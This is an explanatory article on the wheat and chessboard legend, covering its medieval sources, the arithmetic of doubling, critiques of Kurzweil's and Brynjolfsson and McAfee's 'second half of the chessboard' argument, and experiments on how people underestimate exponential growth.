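# The wheat and chessboard legend and the "second half of the chessboard"

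## What is the chessboard legend, and how large do the numbers get?

The wheat and chessboard legend is a story about the invention of chess. When a king offers the game's inventor a reward, the inventor asks for a single grain of wheat for the board's first square and then double the previous amount for every further square (two grains, four, eight and so on) until all sixty-four are filled. The request sounds modest but comes to more than eighteen quintillion grains (a quintillion is a one followed by eighteen zeros), which is far more wheat than the world has. The story is a standard classroom illustration of exponential growth, and teachers use it to introduce powers of two and compound interest. Since 1999, when the American inventor Ray Kurzweil retold it in a book about the future of computers, writers on technology have also used it to argue about what happens when a machine's performance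 keeps doubling.

### The story in Ibn Khallikan's dictionary

The usual reference for the legend is a biographical dictionary that Ibn Khallikan, a judge and scholar, began in 1256 and William MacGuckin de Slane translated into English in the nineteenth century. The story appears in the entry on as-Suli, a courtier in tenth-century Baghdad who played chess so well that his name became proverbial. Many people believed that as-Suli had invented the game, but Ibn Khallikan says that an Indian, Sissa ibn Dahir, invented it to amuse King Shihram.

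Shihram was delighted. He ordered chessboards for the temples, declared the game the best thing anyone could learn because it prepared people for war, and told Sissa to ask for whatever he wanted. Sissa asked for the doubled grains. The king had meant to give something considerable, and he reproached Sissa for wanting so little. Sissa insisted, so the king gave in and sent the order to his officials. They calculated the amount and replied that they didn't have nearly enough wheat. The king refused to believe this and summoned them. They told him that all the wheat in the world would not be enough, and proved it by doing the multiplications for him.

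The ending is good-humoured. Shihram tells Sissa that he admires him for inventing chess, and even more for thinking up such a reward. Shihram remains king and does not execute Sissa. Ibn Khallikan doesn't mention whether Sissa received any wheat.

Ibn Khallikan himself doubted that the total could be so large, until an accountant in Alexandria took him through it on a sheet of paper. The accountant doubled as far as the sixteenth square, which holds 32,768 grains, and said he knew by experiment that this many grains fill a pint measure. (Ibn Khallikan leaves the responsibility for that claim with the accountant.) From there he stopped counting grains and counted containers:

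- By the twentieth square the pint has become sixteen pints, or one *waiba*, which de Slane renders as a peck.
- The fortieth square holds 174,762 *irdabbs*, or bushels. The accountant took this as the contents of one corn store, and no store holds more.
- The fiftieth square fills 1,024 such stores. He took these as the stores of one city, again a generous allowance.
- The sixty-fourth square fills the stores of 16,384 cities.

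The accountant concluded that the world has fewer than 16,384 cities. In his footnotes, de Slane calls the sums exact, and they are, to within a fraction of a bushel at the fortieth square. But the accountant based his conclusion about cities on the circumference of the Earth, which he put at 24,000 miles, and de Slane found this so inconclusive that he supposed Ibn Khallikan had misunderstood what he was told.

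### Older sums and later versions

The problem is much older than 1256. David Singmaster's *Chronology of Recreational Mathematics* (2004) places the first known chessboard problem in the work of the historian al-Yaqubi, around 875. The one-line entry leaves open whether al-Yaqubi told the reward story or only posed the sum, so Ibn Khallikan may not have been the first to tell the story. The next source is al-Masudi, a historian who died around 956. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Chess*, al-Masudi dated the game's invention to the reign of an Indian king, Balhit, and reported that Indians of that time calculated a sum over the squares from 1 to 64 and gave it a cosmological meaning. The Sanskrit scholar A. A. Macdonell, in an 1898 history of early chess, thought this Indian origin plausible. He pointed to Indian mathematicians' fondness for enormous numbers, and to the Arabic word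 for a square of the board, *beit* or "house", which he connected with an Indian term meaning a storehouse or granary.

The sum was certainly in circulation by about the year 1000. The astronomer and mathematician al-Biruni used it in a treatise on calendars as an example of how to write large numbers. He calls it a "well-known calculation" and correctly gives the total as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. His account has no king, inventor or wheat. To convey the size of the number, he treats the units as silver dirhams, packs them into sums of 10,000, loads eight sums on each mule and groups the mules into herds of 10,000. He then fills valleys with the herds and ends with 2,305 mountains, adding that these are "notions that the earth does not contain".

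So the arithmetic was in writing at least two and a half centuries before Ibn Khallikan wrote down the story. How the problem reached Europe is less clear. *Recreational Mathematics*, a chapter published by the American Mathematical Society, says that Fibonacci, Pacioli, Clavius and Tartaglia all copied it from Ibn Khallikan. Fibonacci cannot have done so, because his *Liber Abaci* appeared in 1202, before Ibn Khallikan wrote.

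Almost every detail of the story varies between tellings. De Slane's translation has wheat, but Encyclopaedia Iranica's summary of the same passage has rice. Scientific American's *Invention of Chess*, reporting on a French book about the game, names the inventor Sisla and the king Sirham. The astronomer Carl Sagan set the story in Persia. The king makes the inventor a high adviser in some versions and has him killed in others. Chess also has other origin legends. In the *Shahnama*, the Persian national epic, a prince invents the game to explain to his mother how his brother died in battle, and the story has no request for grain. De Slane remarked that nothing certain is known of Sissa, Shihram or Balhit. The first firm mention of chess in India dates from the sixth century, and who invented it remains obscure.

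### The arithmetic of the board

Since the first square holds one grain and each later square holds twice the one before, square *n* holds 2ⁿ⁻¹ grains. The fourth square, for instance, holds 2³ = 8. The first *n* squares together hold 2ⁿ − 1. To prove it, write the total as *S*, double it, and set one line under the other:

S = 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹

2S = 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ

Every term in the first line except the 1 also appears in the second, so subtracting the first line from the second cancels everything but the 2ⁿ and the 1, leaving S = 2ⁿ − 1. For four squares, 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 16 − 1 = 15. Albiruni states the same rule in words, as doubling the largest number and subtracting the smallest.

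He also had a shortcut that avoids most of the doubling. Squaring the number of grains on any square gives the number on the square twice as far from the first. The second square holds 2 grains, so repeated squaring gives 4 on the third, 16 on the fifth, 256 on the ninth, 65,536 on the seventeenth, 4,294,967,296 on the thirty-third, and 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 on an imaginary sixty-fifth. Subtracting one from that last number gives the total for the whole board, after six multiplications.

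In the table below the weights assume 65 milligrams a grain, roughly the old unit of weight that bears the name "grain".

| Square | Grains on that square | Weight of all grains so far |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 17 grams |
| 16 | 32,768 | 4.3 kilograms |
| 24 | 8,388,608 | 1.1 tonnes |
| 32 | 2,147,483,648 | 279 tonnes |
| 40 | 549,755,813,888 | 71,000 tonnes |
| 48 | about 141 trillion | 18 million tonnes |
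| 56 | about 36 quadrillion | 4.7 billion tonnes |
| 64 | about 9.2 quintillion | 1.2 trillion tonnes |

The first half of the board, squares 1 to 32, holds 4,294,967,295 grains. They weigh 279 tonnes, a large amount but one a king could supply. The second half holds exactly 4,294,967,296 times as much as the first. The whole board weighs about 1.2 trillion tonnes, more than 1,400 times the 2025/26 world wheat harvest of about 842 million tonnes. The running total passes that harvest at square 54. Even with a lighter grain of 40 milligrams, filling the board would take more than 800 such harvests, and the running total would pass one harvest at square 55.

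Each square, from the first to the last, holds one grain more than all the earlier squares put together. Square *n* holds 2ⁿ⁻¹ grains, and the squares before it hold 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1. Albiruni's example is the sixth square, with 32 grains, against 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31. The newest doubling therefore always outweighs everything before it, and arguments about technology rely heavily on this property. The Alexandrian accountant filled his 16,384 cities from the last square alone, and the other sixty-three squares would fill as many again, short by a single grain.

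### Exponential growth and how to read it

The grains follow a pattern called exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by a constant factor in each equal period, rather than by a constant amount as in linear growth. Suppose Sissa had asked for 1,000 grains on the first square, 2,000 on the second, 3,000 on the third, and so on. This linear request looks much larger, and it stays ahead of doubling for fourteen squares. On the fifteenth, doubling gives 16,384 grains and the linear request gives 15,000, and doubling stays ahead from then on. Making the linear request a thousand times larger, with a million grains on the first square and a million more on each square after that, delays the crossing by only eleven squares, to square 26.

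The constant factor need not be two. A savings account that grows by 7% a year is growing exponentially, and so is a population that grows by 1%. Each takes a fixed time to double, called its doubling time. For growth at a rate *r* per period, the doubling time is log 2 ÷ log(1 + *r*) periods. At 7% a year this is a little over ten years, and at 1% about seventy. A quantity that grows tenfold every year doubles every 3.6 months. "Exponential" therefore describes the shape of the growth rather than its speed, although in everyday speech the word often just means "fast". The legend does not include a doubling time. Thirty-two doublings take 32 years if the doubling time is one year, and more than two thousand years if it is seventy.

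Exponential growth is hard to show in a bar chart. If the bar for square 64 were one metre tall, the bar for square 63 would be half a metre, the bar for square 54 about a millimetre, and the bar for square 32 about as tall as an atom. The chart would look flat for most of the board and then rise steeply. Where the rise seems to begin depends on where the chart ends. If the chart stopped at square 40 and were rescaled to make that bar a metre tall, the flat part would end in the thirties.

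A logarithmic scale avoids this problem by making equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Every doubling then takes up the same distance. If that distance is one centimetre, square 2 sits one centimetre above square 1, square 33 sits one centimetre above square 32, and the whole board forms a straight line that rises 63 centimetres. The slope of the line gives the doubling time (steeper means shorter), and a bend means the growth rate has changed. But the scale hides absolute size, because the same centimetre represents an increase of one grain between squares 1 and 2 and of 4.6 quintillion grains between squares 63 and 64.

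Shihram's officials ran out of wheat, and in practice exponential growth always runs out of something. Sagan made the point with bacteria, which would soon devour everything if they kept doubling. A common model for growth under such a limit is the logistic curve, or S-curve. It looks exponential at first, slows after an inflection point, and levels off at a ceiling. The table compares doubling from 1 with a logistic curve that also starts at 1 and initially grows at almost the same rate, but has a ceiling of 1,000.

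| Step | Plain doubling | Logistic curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

The logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half the ceiling, just before step 10. Until then it grows by more at each step than at the one before, and afterwards it grows by less. Raising the ceiling tenfold, to 10,000, delays the inflection point by only a little over three steps. Forecasting from the early steps is difficult because the two curves are so close. After five steps the exponential curve is at 32 and the logistic curve is at 31, so a measurement error of a few per cent would be enough to hide the difference.

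## What is the "second half of the chessboard" argument, and does it hold?

The argument is that a steadily doubling technology changes little during its first 32 doublings, then begins to transform society in the second half of the board. Ray Kurzweil made this argument about computers. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later dated the halfway point to 2006. That date depends on assumptions they chose fairly freely, and the middle of the board has no special mathematical significance. A weaker version of the argument holds, because growth at a constant rate can still cross a fixed threshold abruptly.

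### Kurzweil's count of the squares

Kurzweil (2001) moved the story to China and replaced the wheat with rice in *Turing's Prophecy*, a lecture he gave in June 1995 and published in August 2001. In his telling, little happens on the first 32 squares. By the end of them, the inventor has about four billion grains, the crop of a tenth of a square mile, and the emperor has begun to notice. In the second half, either the emperor goes bankrupt or the inventor loses his head. Kurzweil thought it unclear which outcome awaited the modern world.

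He then matched the history of computing to the squares of the board. Square one is the Second World War, when Konrad Zuse built a programmable computer in Germany and Alan Turing's colleagues built code-breaking machines in Britain. Each later square stands for one doubling of performance. The 1950s cover squares 6 to 11, and the early 1980s reach square 25. By 1995 there had been about 32 doublings, so computing had just finished the first half. Kurzweil extended the count to square 50 in 2020 and square 64 in 2040.

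Writers usually credit the phrase "second half of the chessboard" to Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but the passage appears almost word for word in his lecture, which is dated 1995. He could have revised the lecture before publishing it in 2001, but the text still has the software company Novell buying Apple in 1996. That purchase never happened, and nobody would have added it later, so the 1995 date is probably right.

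Kurzweil's count barely changed in those years. In the book he again put the present at about 32 doublings, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), an essay dated January of that year, put it at slightly more than 32. At 18 months per doubling, nearly four more doublings should have occurred since the lecture.

The lecture is written as if from the year 2030, so it is full of dated predictions. Three of them are easy to check:

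- **Electronic books.** Kurzweil expected portable wireless screens to match paper by 1997, with at least 300 dots per inch and full colour. American paper use would then halve by the end of the decade. Amazon's first Kindle went on sale in 2007 with a grey screen of 167 dots per inch, and Apple's iPhone 4 passed 300 in colour in 2010. American paper use was still rising in the late 1990s.
- **Translating telephones.** He expected telephone companies to sell a service that translated conversations in the early 2000s. The Japanese operator NTT Docomo launched one in 2012.
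- **A personal computer equal to the brain.** He expected this in 2020, and estimated the brain at 20 million billion calculations a second (100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that make 200 calculations a second). A leading graphics card of 2020, Nvidia's RTX 3090, managed about 36 trillion standard operations a second, less than a five-hundredth of that. Its faster, less precise modes narrowed the gap without closing it.

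The first two came at least about ten years late. Knowing the doubling rate did not enable Kurzweil to predict when particular products would arrive, even a few doublings ahead.

### Brynjolfsson and McAfee's date of 2006

In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), a short e-book about automation and jobs, Brynjolfsson and McAfee used the story to estimate which square American business had reached. They started from 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis began to list information technology as a category of business investment, and took 18 months as the doubling time. At that rate, 32 doublings take 48 years and end in 2006. The Boston radio station WBUR reprinted the passage in *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012), and Brynjolfsson and McAfee repeated the calculation with the same numbers in *The Second Machine Age* (2014).

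In 2011 they offered three technologies as evidence. The first was Google's self-driving car, which by October 2010 had driven more than 1,000 miles with no human help and 140,000 with a little. Only six years earlier, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had given driving in traffic as an example of work that computers could not easily take over. The second was Watson, an IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. The third was a program that translated customers' typed messages, and about 90% of users found it useful. The 2014 book added computer-written news stories, cheap and flexible factory robots, and inexpensive devices that combined a phone, sensors and a computer.

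Some of this was premature. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote in 2011 that the challenge of automatic driving "has largely been met", but Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the general public only in 2020, in Phoenix. They also mentioned plans to use Watson for medical diagnosis, and IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022.

Their hardware comparison shows a much larger improvement than doubling every 18 months would produce. ASCI Red, a government supercomputer that cost $55 million, reached 1.8 trillion calculations a second in 1997, and Sony's PlayStation 3 matched it nine years later for about $500. Six doublings in those nine years would give a 64-fold improvement, but the price fell 110,000-fold. Most of that fall must have had other causes, such as mass production and a looser way of counting the console's calculations.

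The economy didn't speed up after 2006 either. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, first circulated in 2017, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson reported that measured productivity growth had fallen by half or more over the previous decade throughout the developed world. The figures show no visible break at 2006, but this doesn't mean the technology had stalled, because firms take years to reorganise around a new tool. Wladawsky-Berger (2011), a former IBM executive who reviewed the e-book warmly, also noted that people and organisations need time to adapt.

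### Why square 33 is not special

Brynjolfsson and McAfee raise the main objection themselves. A few pages before the chessboard, they imagine a family of tribbles, furry creatures from *Star Trek*, that doubles every day. They point out that the growth may look sudden on an ordinary graph, but the doubling has gone on throughout "with no accelerations or disruptions". They call their calculation of the 2006 date "just a fun little exercise" and accept that other assumptions would move it. They still conclude that computing is now in "a different regime".

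The point about the tribbles also applies to the grains. If a quantity doubles every *T* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(*s*/*T*) over any *s* years, no matter when those years begin. If we call 4,294,967,296 grains a heap, then square 33 holds one heap, square 34 two, square 35 four, and so on. The second half is therefore a copy of the first with heaps in place of grains, and no one could tell from the pattern of growth alone which half they were in.

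The midpoint also depends on the board having 64 squares, but a technology has no fixed number of doublings. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to be "still going strong" when computers reached square 64 in 2040. If he had used the hundred-square board of international draughts, the second half would have begun after 50 doublings.

Even if 32 is the right number, the date depends on when the count starts and how long a doubling takes. This table gives the year in which 32 doublings end.

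| Count starts from | 12 months each | 18 months each | 24 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941, Zuse's computer | 1973 | 1989 | 2005 |
| 1958, US investment statistics | 1990 | 2006 | 2022 |
| 1965, Moore's first article | 1997 | 2013 | 2029 |

The 2006 date assumes a doubling every 18 months, but that figure did not come from Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named. In 1965 Moore wrote that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every 12 months, and in 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. The actual doubling period falls between the two. The first integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby built in 1958, had one transistor. AMD's Tahiti graphics chip, on sale from January 2012, had 4.31 billion, just over 2³². By transistor count, then, the thirty-second doubling came around the start of 2012.

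The date changes far more if software is counted as well. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the computer scientist Martin Grötschel, who found that computers solved a standard optimisation problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors contributed a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. That is about 25 doublings in 15 years, or one every seven months. At that pace, 32 doublings take 19 years.

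Important changes also came in the first half of the board. Kurzweil credits the code-breaking machines of the earliest squares with helping to win the Battle of Britain, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee place the personal computer and the World Wide Web in the first half. The steam engine is even harder to reconcile with the argument. It transformed the world although, by Brynjolfsson and McAfee's account, its efficiency doubled only three or four times in the two centuries after James Watt's improvements, which takes it no further than the fifth square. They remark that at this rate it would need a millennium to reach the second half, but it would actually need between 1,600 and 2,100 years.

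### Thresholds that stay where they are

A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that the king's stores are fixed while the number of grains keeps doubling. If each grain weighs *m* and the stores hold a weight *H*, the king runs out on the first square *n* for which (2ⁿ − 1) × *m* exceeds *H*, which is roughly log₂(*H*/*m*), rounded up.

For grains of 65 milligrams and the world wheat harvest, log₂(*H*/*m*) is 53.5, which again gives square 54. A kingdom that harvests one million tonnes runs out on square 44, and a landowner with 100 tonnes runs out on square 31. In each case, most of the wheat goes in the last few squares. The kingdom has handed over only 7% of its harvest by square 40, four squares before it runs out. A king runs out on square 33 only if his stores hold between 279 and 558 tonnes.

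Some technologies also become feasible only when computing power passes a fixed threshold. Watson needed hardware about a hundred times as powerful as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings, or about ten years at 18 months each. A machine like Watson was therefore out of reach in 1997 and feasible about a decade later, regardless of which square of the chessboard computing had reached.

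Public attention can work in the same way. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil compares two periods in which the internet quadrupled in size in two years. In the 1980s it grew from 20,000 connected computers to 80,000, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, and the general public noticed.

So the argument is right that smooth growth can produce sudden events, but this doesn't support the claim that a quiet first half is followed by a dramatic second half. Each product has its own threshold, which a forecaster has to work out from what the product needs. Some thresholds fall early on the board, some fall late, and others depend on parts that don't follow Moore's law, such as batteries, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee give as an example.

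### Can anyone fill the board?

A different objection is that the doubling has to stop, as Carl Sagan argued from his bacteria in *Billions and Billions* (1997). (The weight that Science World, in *Sagan & The Chessboard*, gives for the full board, 75 billion tonnes, is too low. It implies grains of four milligrams, about a tenth of what a grain of wheat weighs.)

Donella Meadows and three colleagues had used the story for the same purpose in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study of population and natural resources. In its first chapter, *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the king's rice runs out long before square 64. They add a riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and would cover a pond in 30 days. The lily covers about one part in 33,000 of the pond on day 15 and half of it on day 29, which leaves the owner one day to act.

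They also calculated how little a larger stock helps when use keeps growing. If a resource would last *s* years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate *r* a year, it will last ln(*rs* + 1) ÷ *r* years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The known chromium reserves of 1970 would have lasted 420 years at constant use, but only 95 years with use growing by 2.6% a year. At that growth rate, five times as much chromium would last 154 years, so quintupling the stock adds only 59 years.

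The mathematics is correct, but the limits and the growth rates both changed. Meadows and her colleagues expected a world population of around seven billion in 2000, but it was about 6.1 billion because growth had slowed. By the same formula, the oil reserves known in 1970 would have lasted 20 years, but companies kept finding more, and known reserves today are several times larger. Doubling must end eventually, but knowing this doesn't let anyone predict when.

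Kurzweil answers with his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that technological progress is exponential because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He accepts that rabbits in Australia multiply only until they run out of food, and that any single technology follows an S-curve. But he argues that as one curve flattens, a new technology starts another, and the curves together continue the exponential. Computing had already done this four times, moving from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil acknowledges that matter and energy set a final limit, but he puts it more than a century away.

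Kurzweil's mathematical model assumes that computing power is proportional to *W*, the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these assumptions give d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, so *W* grows exponentially. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, *k* rises with it and the growth rate itself increases, which he calls double exponential growth.

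The argument depends on knowledge getting no harder to find. If doubling *W* raised the speed of discovery by only 41% (so that d*W*/d*t* grew with the square root of *W*), progress would grow with the square of time, not exponentially. Meadows and her colleagues found a similar pattern in farming, which they called the law of increasing costs. To grow 34% more food between 1951 and 1966, the world's farmers increased their yearly spending on tractors by 63% and on nitrate fertiliser by 146%.

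Stacking S-curves also requires a steady supply of new technologies, because even a tenfold higher ceiling delays the slowdown only briefly. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the Intel executive Mike Marberry as saying, in effect, that the chip industry had changed its technology every five to seven years for four decades. With a doubling every two years, each change had to bring a six- to elevenfold improvement. Airliners, by contrast, fly no faster now than they did in the 1960s, because no successor to the subsonic jet has covered its costs.

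### Moore's law since 2001

In the 1995 lecture, Kurzweil used "Moore's law" to mean all progress in computing since 1890, so he could expect it to be thriving in 2040. In the 2001 essay, he used it only for integrated circuits and expected it to end by 2019.

Transistor counts have kept rising past that deadline, though the improvements have become harder to get. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022, an average of one doubling every two years. But Intel took about five years to move from its 2014 generation of chips to the next. Nvidia reached 208 billion transistors in 2024 by joining two chips, each with only 30% more than the H100. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, almost stopped rising around 2005, just before the supposed start of the second half.

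Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to take over next. Memory makers have adopted them and now stack more than 300 layers of storage cells, but processors are still mostly flat. None of the more exotic successors he listed, from nanotubes to DNA computing, has replaced silicon.

Kurzweil considers computing per dollar a better measure than transistor counts. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation, or one doubling roughly every 16 months. In 2001, however, he had put the doubling time at one year and expected it to shorten. The curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines implies a 220,000-fold gain between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times what he later reported. Computing per dollar kept growing exponentially, as he had predicted, but the doublings came more slowly than before.

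## Do people underestimate exponential growth?

People do underestimate exponential growth, at least when they have to guess. In experiments since the 1970s, most people who estimated the result of fast exponential growth without a calculator gave answers that were far too low, as King Shihram did. Psychologists call this exponential-growth bias. The bias is much smaller when the question gives a doubling time instead of a percentage. Some low guesses may also be sensible forecasts, because real growth usually slows down.

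### A pollution index from 1975

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran the best-known early experiment in 1975. They showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value five years later. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the correct answer is about 22,000. According to the legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022), about 90% of the participants gave less than half that figure, and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

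Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, report that most people extended such series as if the yearly factor were about 1.2, apart from a small correction that varied from person to person. Growth at that rate takes the index from 148 to only about 400. Someone who added the last increase, 93, five more times would reach 613, so saying that people think in straight lines, if anything, understates their error. People who saw a graph instead of numbers did even worse.

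Hanjo Hamann criticised the study's design in *PNAS* in 2022. One weakness is clear from the numbers alone, because five values don't determine how a series continues. A quadratic curve through the last three values reaches 1,483 five years later. A fourth-degree curve through all five reaches 4,353, still less than a fifth of the expected answer. Anyone who continued the series along either curve would have counted as a gross underestimator.

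Later experiments avoid this problem if they state the growth rate outright, or if they ask about events that have already happened.

### Thirty days of an epidemic

In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) told participants the growth rate. They surveyed 227 people online on 25 and 26 March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. Nearly all were students at Swiss universities, most commonly in law, medicine and architecture; students of mathematics, science and engineering were excluded. Participants were each paid ten Swiss francs regardless of accuracy and agreed not to use a calculator.

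Participants read about a country with 974 infections and answered questions about the situation 30 days later. One group was told that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other that they doubled every three days, which is almost exactly the same rate. In a slower scenario, cases grew by 9% a day, or doubled every eight days. Participants also estimated how many infections the country would avoid if hand-washing and social distancing cut the faster rate to the slower one.

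| Question | True answer | Median, given a percentage | Share too low | Median, given a doubling time | Share too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% | 15,000 | 41% |
| Fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% | 256,000 | 67% |
| Infections avoided | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 94% | 82,000 | 87% |

When growth was fast and stated as a percentage, the median answer was about 1/65 of the correct figure. Stating the growth as a doubling time instead made the median 17 times higher, and when growth was slow, the median slightly exceeded the correct figure.

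Doubling times probably help because people can count the doublings. Cases that double every three days double ten times in 30 days, and the starting number, 974, is close to 1,000. The median answer of 256,000 is what 1,000 becomes after eight doublings, so some participants may have doubled in their heads and lost count or stopped early. In the slow case, 1,000 becomes 8,000 by day 24 and 16,000 by day 32, which makes 15,000 a natural guess for day 30. With a growth rate of 26%, people would have to multiply 1.26 by itself thirty times, which is too hard for most to do in their heads. Schonger and Sele recommend converting percentages with the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the percentage growth rate to give an approximate doubling time. At 9% this gives the correct eight days. At 26% it gives 2.8 days instead of three, and over 30 days that small error leads to an estimate of 1.8 million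 cases, nearly double the correct number.

The answer to the question about avoided infections is just the fast-growth figure minus the slow-growth figure, but only 23% of the percentage group and 15% of the doubling-time group gave an answer that matched their own two estimates. Most of the others gave a lower number. Among people who saw this question before the other two, answers rose by only 37 cases in the percentage group and 14 in the doubling-time group for every 100 cases of difference between their own estimates. People who misjudge how fast something grows can therefore make an even larger error about the benefit of slowing it down.

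*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), an earlier report on the same experiment, includes two more groups. Schonger and Sele asked them how much longer the country would take to reach a million cases with the measures in place. The median participant correctly answered about 50 days. The time to reach a fixed number of cases is proportional to the doubling time, so this version of the problem can be solved without exponential reasoning.

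At the end, the participants saw the fast-growth question again and judged how most others had answered it. In the percentage group, 83% said that most others' answers were too low or far too low, and in the doubling-time group 91% did. Most of them had also answered too low. They may have thought the warning applied only to other people, since the questionnaire did not ask them to assess their own answers. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, tested self-knowledge more directly by offering to sell people help with the arithmetic. The amount people would pay was only weakly related to how much the help would have improved their answers.

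### Three models of the error

Researchers have tried to model these mistakes with formulas. If a quantity starts at *K* and grows at a rate *r* per period, its true value after *t* periods is *K*(1 + *r*)ᵗ. Each model replaces this with the value a biased person would expect.

- **Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975)** assume that people multiply by α(1 + *r*)^β in every period instead of by 1 + *r*. The exponent β, below one, shrinks the growth they perceive, and α, at or slightly above one, partly makes up for it. An unbiased person has α = β = 1.
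- **Stango and Zinman (2009)** drop α and keep the exponent, which gives *K*(1 + *r*)^(β*t*). A biased person reasons as if only a fraction β of the time had passed.
- **Levy and Tasoff (2016)** take a weighted average of the true value and linear growth, *wK*(1 + *r*)ᵗ + (1 − *w*)*K*(1 + *rt*). At *w* = 1 the person is right, and at *w* = 0 the person adds the same amount every period.

The median answer in the percentage group was 15,000 cases. Over 30 days, 974 cases growing at 26% a day become 999,253, while linear growth of 253 cases a day gives 974 × (1 + 30 × 0.26), or about 8,600. In Stango and Zinman's model, the median answer implies β = ln(15,000/974) ÷ (30 × ln 1.26), or about 0.39, as if 12 days had passed instead of 30. In Levy and Tasoff's model, it implies *w* = (15,000 − 8,571) ÷ (999,253 − 8,571), or 0.6%.

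| | 26% a day | 9% a day |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 999,253 | 12,923 |
| Purely linear growth | 8,571 | 3,604 |
| Median answer | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Stango and Zinman's exponent β | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Levy and Tasoff's weight *w* | 0.6% | 15% |

Neither model's parameter is about the same in both columns, as it would be if the model described a stable habit of mind. In the slow case, an exponent of 0.39 predicts a median of 2,700 and a weight of 0.6% predicts about 3,700, both well below the 5,000 that people gave.

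The oldest model does better, fitting both medians with β = 0.25 and α = 1.03. Two free parameters can always fit two numbers, so the fit itself proves nothing, but these values are close to those from the experiments of the 1970s. For those experiments, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, give an α of 1.0 or a little above and a β typically below 0.2. Dutch and Swiss participants, tested more than four decades apart on quite different questions, seem to have made errors of a similar size.

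Schonger and Sele call all three "as-if" models, because the models are meant to predict people's answers without describing how people reach them. Psychologists have argued about how people reason since 1977, when G. V. Jones suggested that they fit simple polynomial curves, like the quadratic that gave 1,483 for the pollution index. Wagenaar and his colleagues held that people recognise the growth as exponential but misjudge its parameters. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, sided with Wagenaar but accepted that the existing data could not settle the dispute.

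### What reduces the bias

People predict exponential change better when the series falls instead of rises. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which reaches 3 after five more steps, and allowed 30 seconds for each. Among those who predicted a value, the best quarter gave accurate answers, and the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, compared with about 0.2 for rising series. The numbers shown already cover most of the fall, and the answer can't go below zero, so there is little room for error. Many rising quantities can be restated as falling ones. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest reporting inflation as the litres of petrol that one dollar buys, and one could likewise report progress in computing as the falling price of a calculation.

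Breaking the forecast into steps improves estimates in some experiments but not in others. Wagenaar and Timmers asked people to extend a series year by year and found no improvement, because people applied the same small multiplier at every step. But *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reported a large improvement. The researchers told American participants how many coronavirus cases the country had and that the number doubled every three days. Some participants estimated the total 15 days later directly, while others first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher. The results are compatible, because Lammers and colleagues supplied the multiplier and matched the steps to it, while Wagenaar and Timmers left people to work out the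 multiplier from the data, and they got it wrong.

Lammers and colleagues ran two other studies, also in the second half of March 2020. In one, people recalled the number of American cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. Because the question was about the past, nobody could defend a low guess by saying that the epidemic might slow down. But the question tested memory of the news as well as intuition, and someone who remembered one rough figure for the whole week would have produced much the same pattern.

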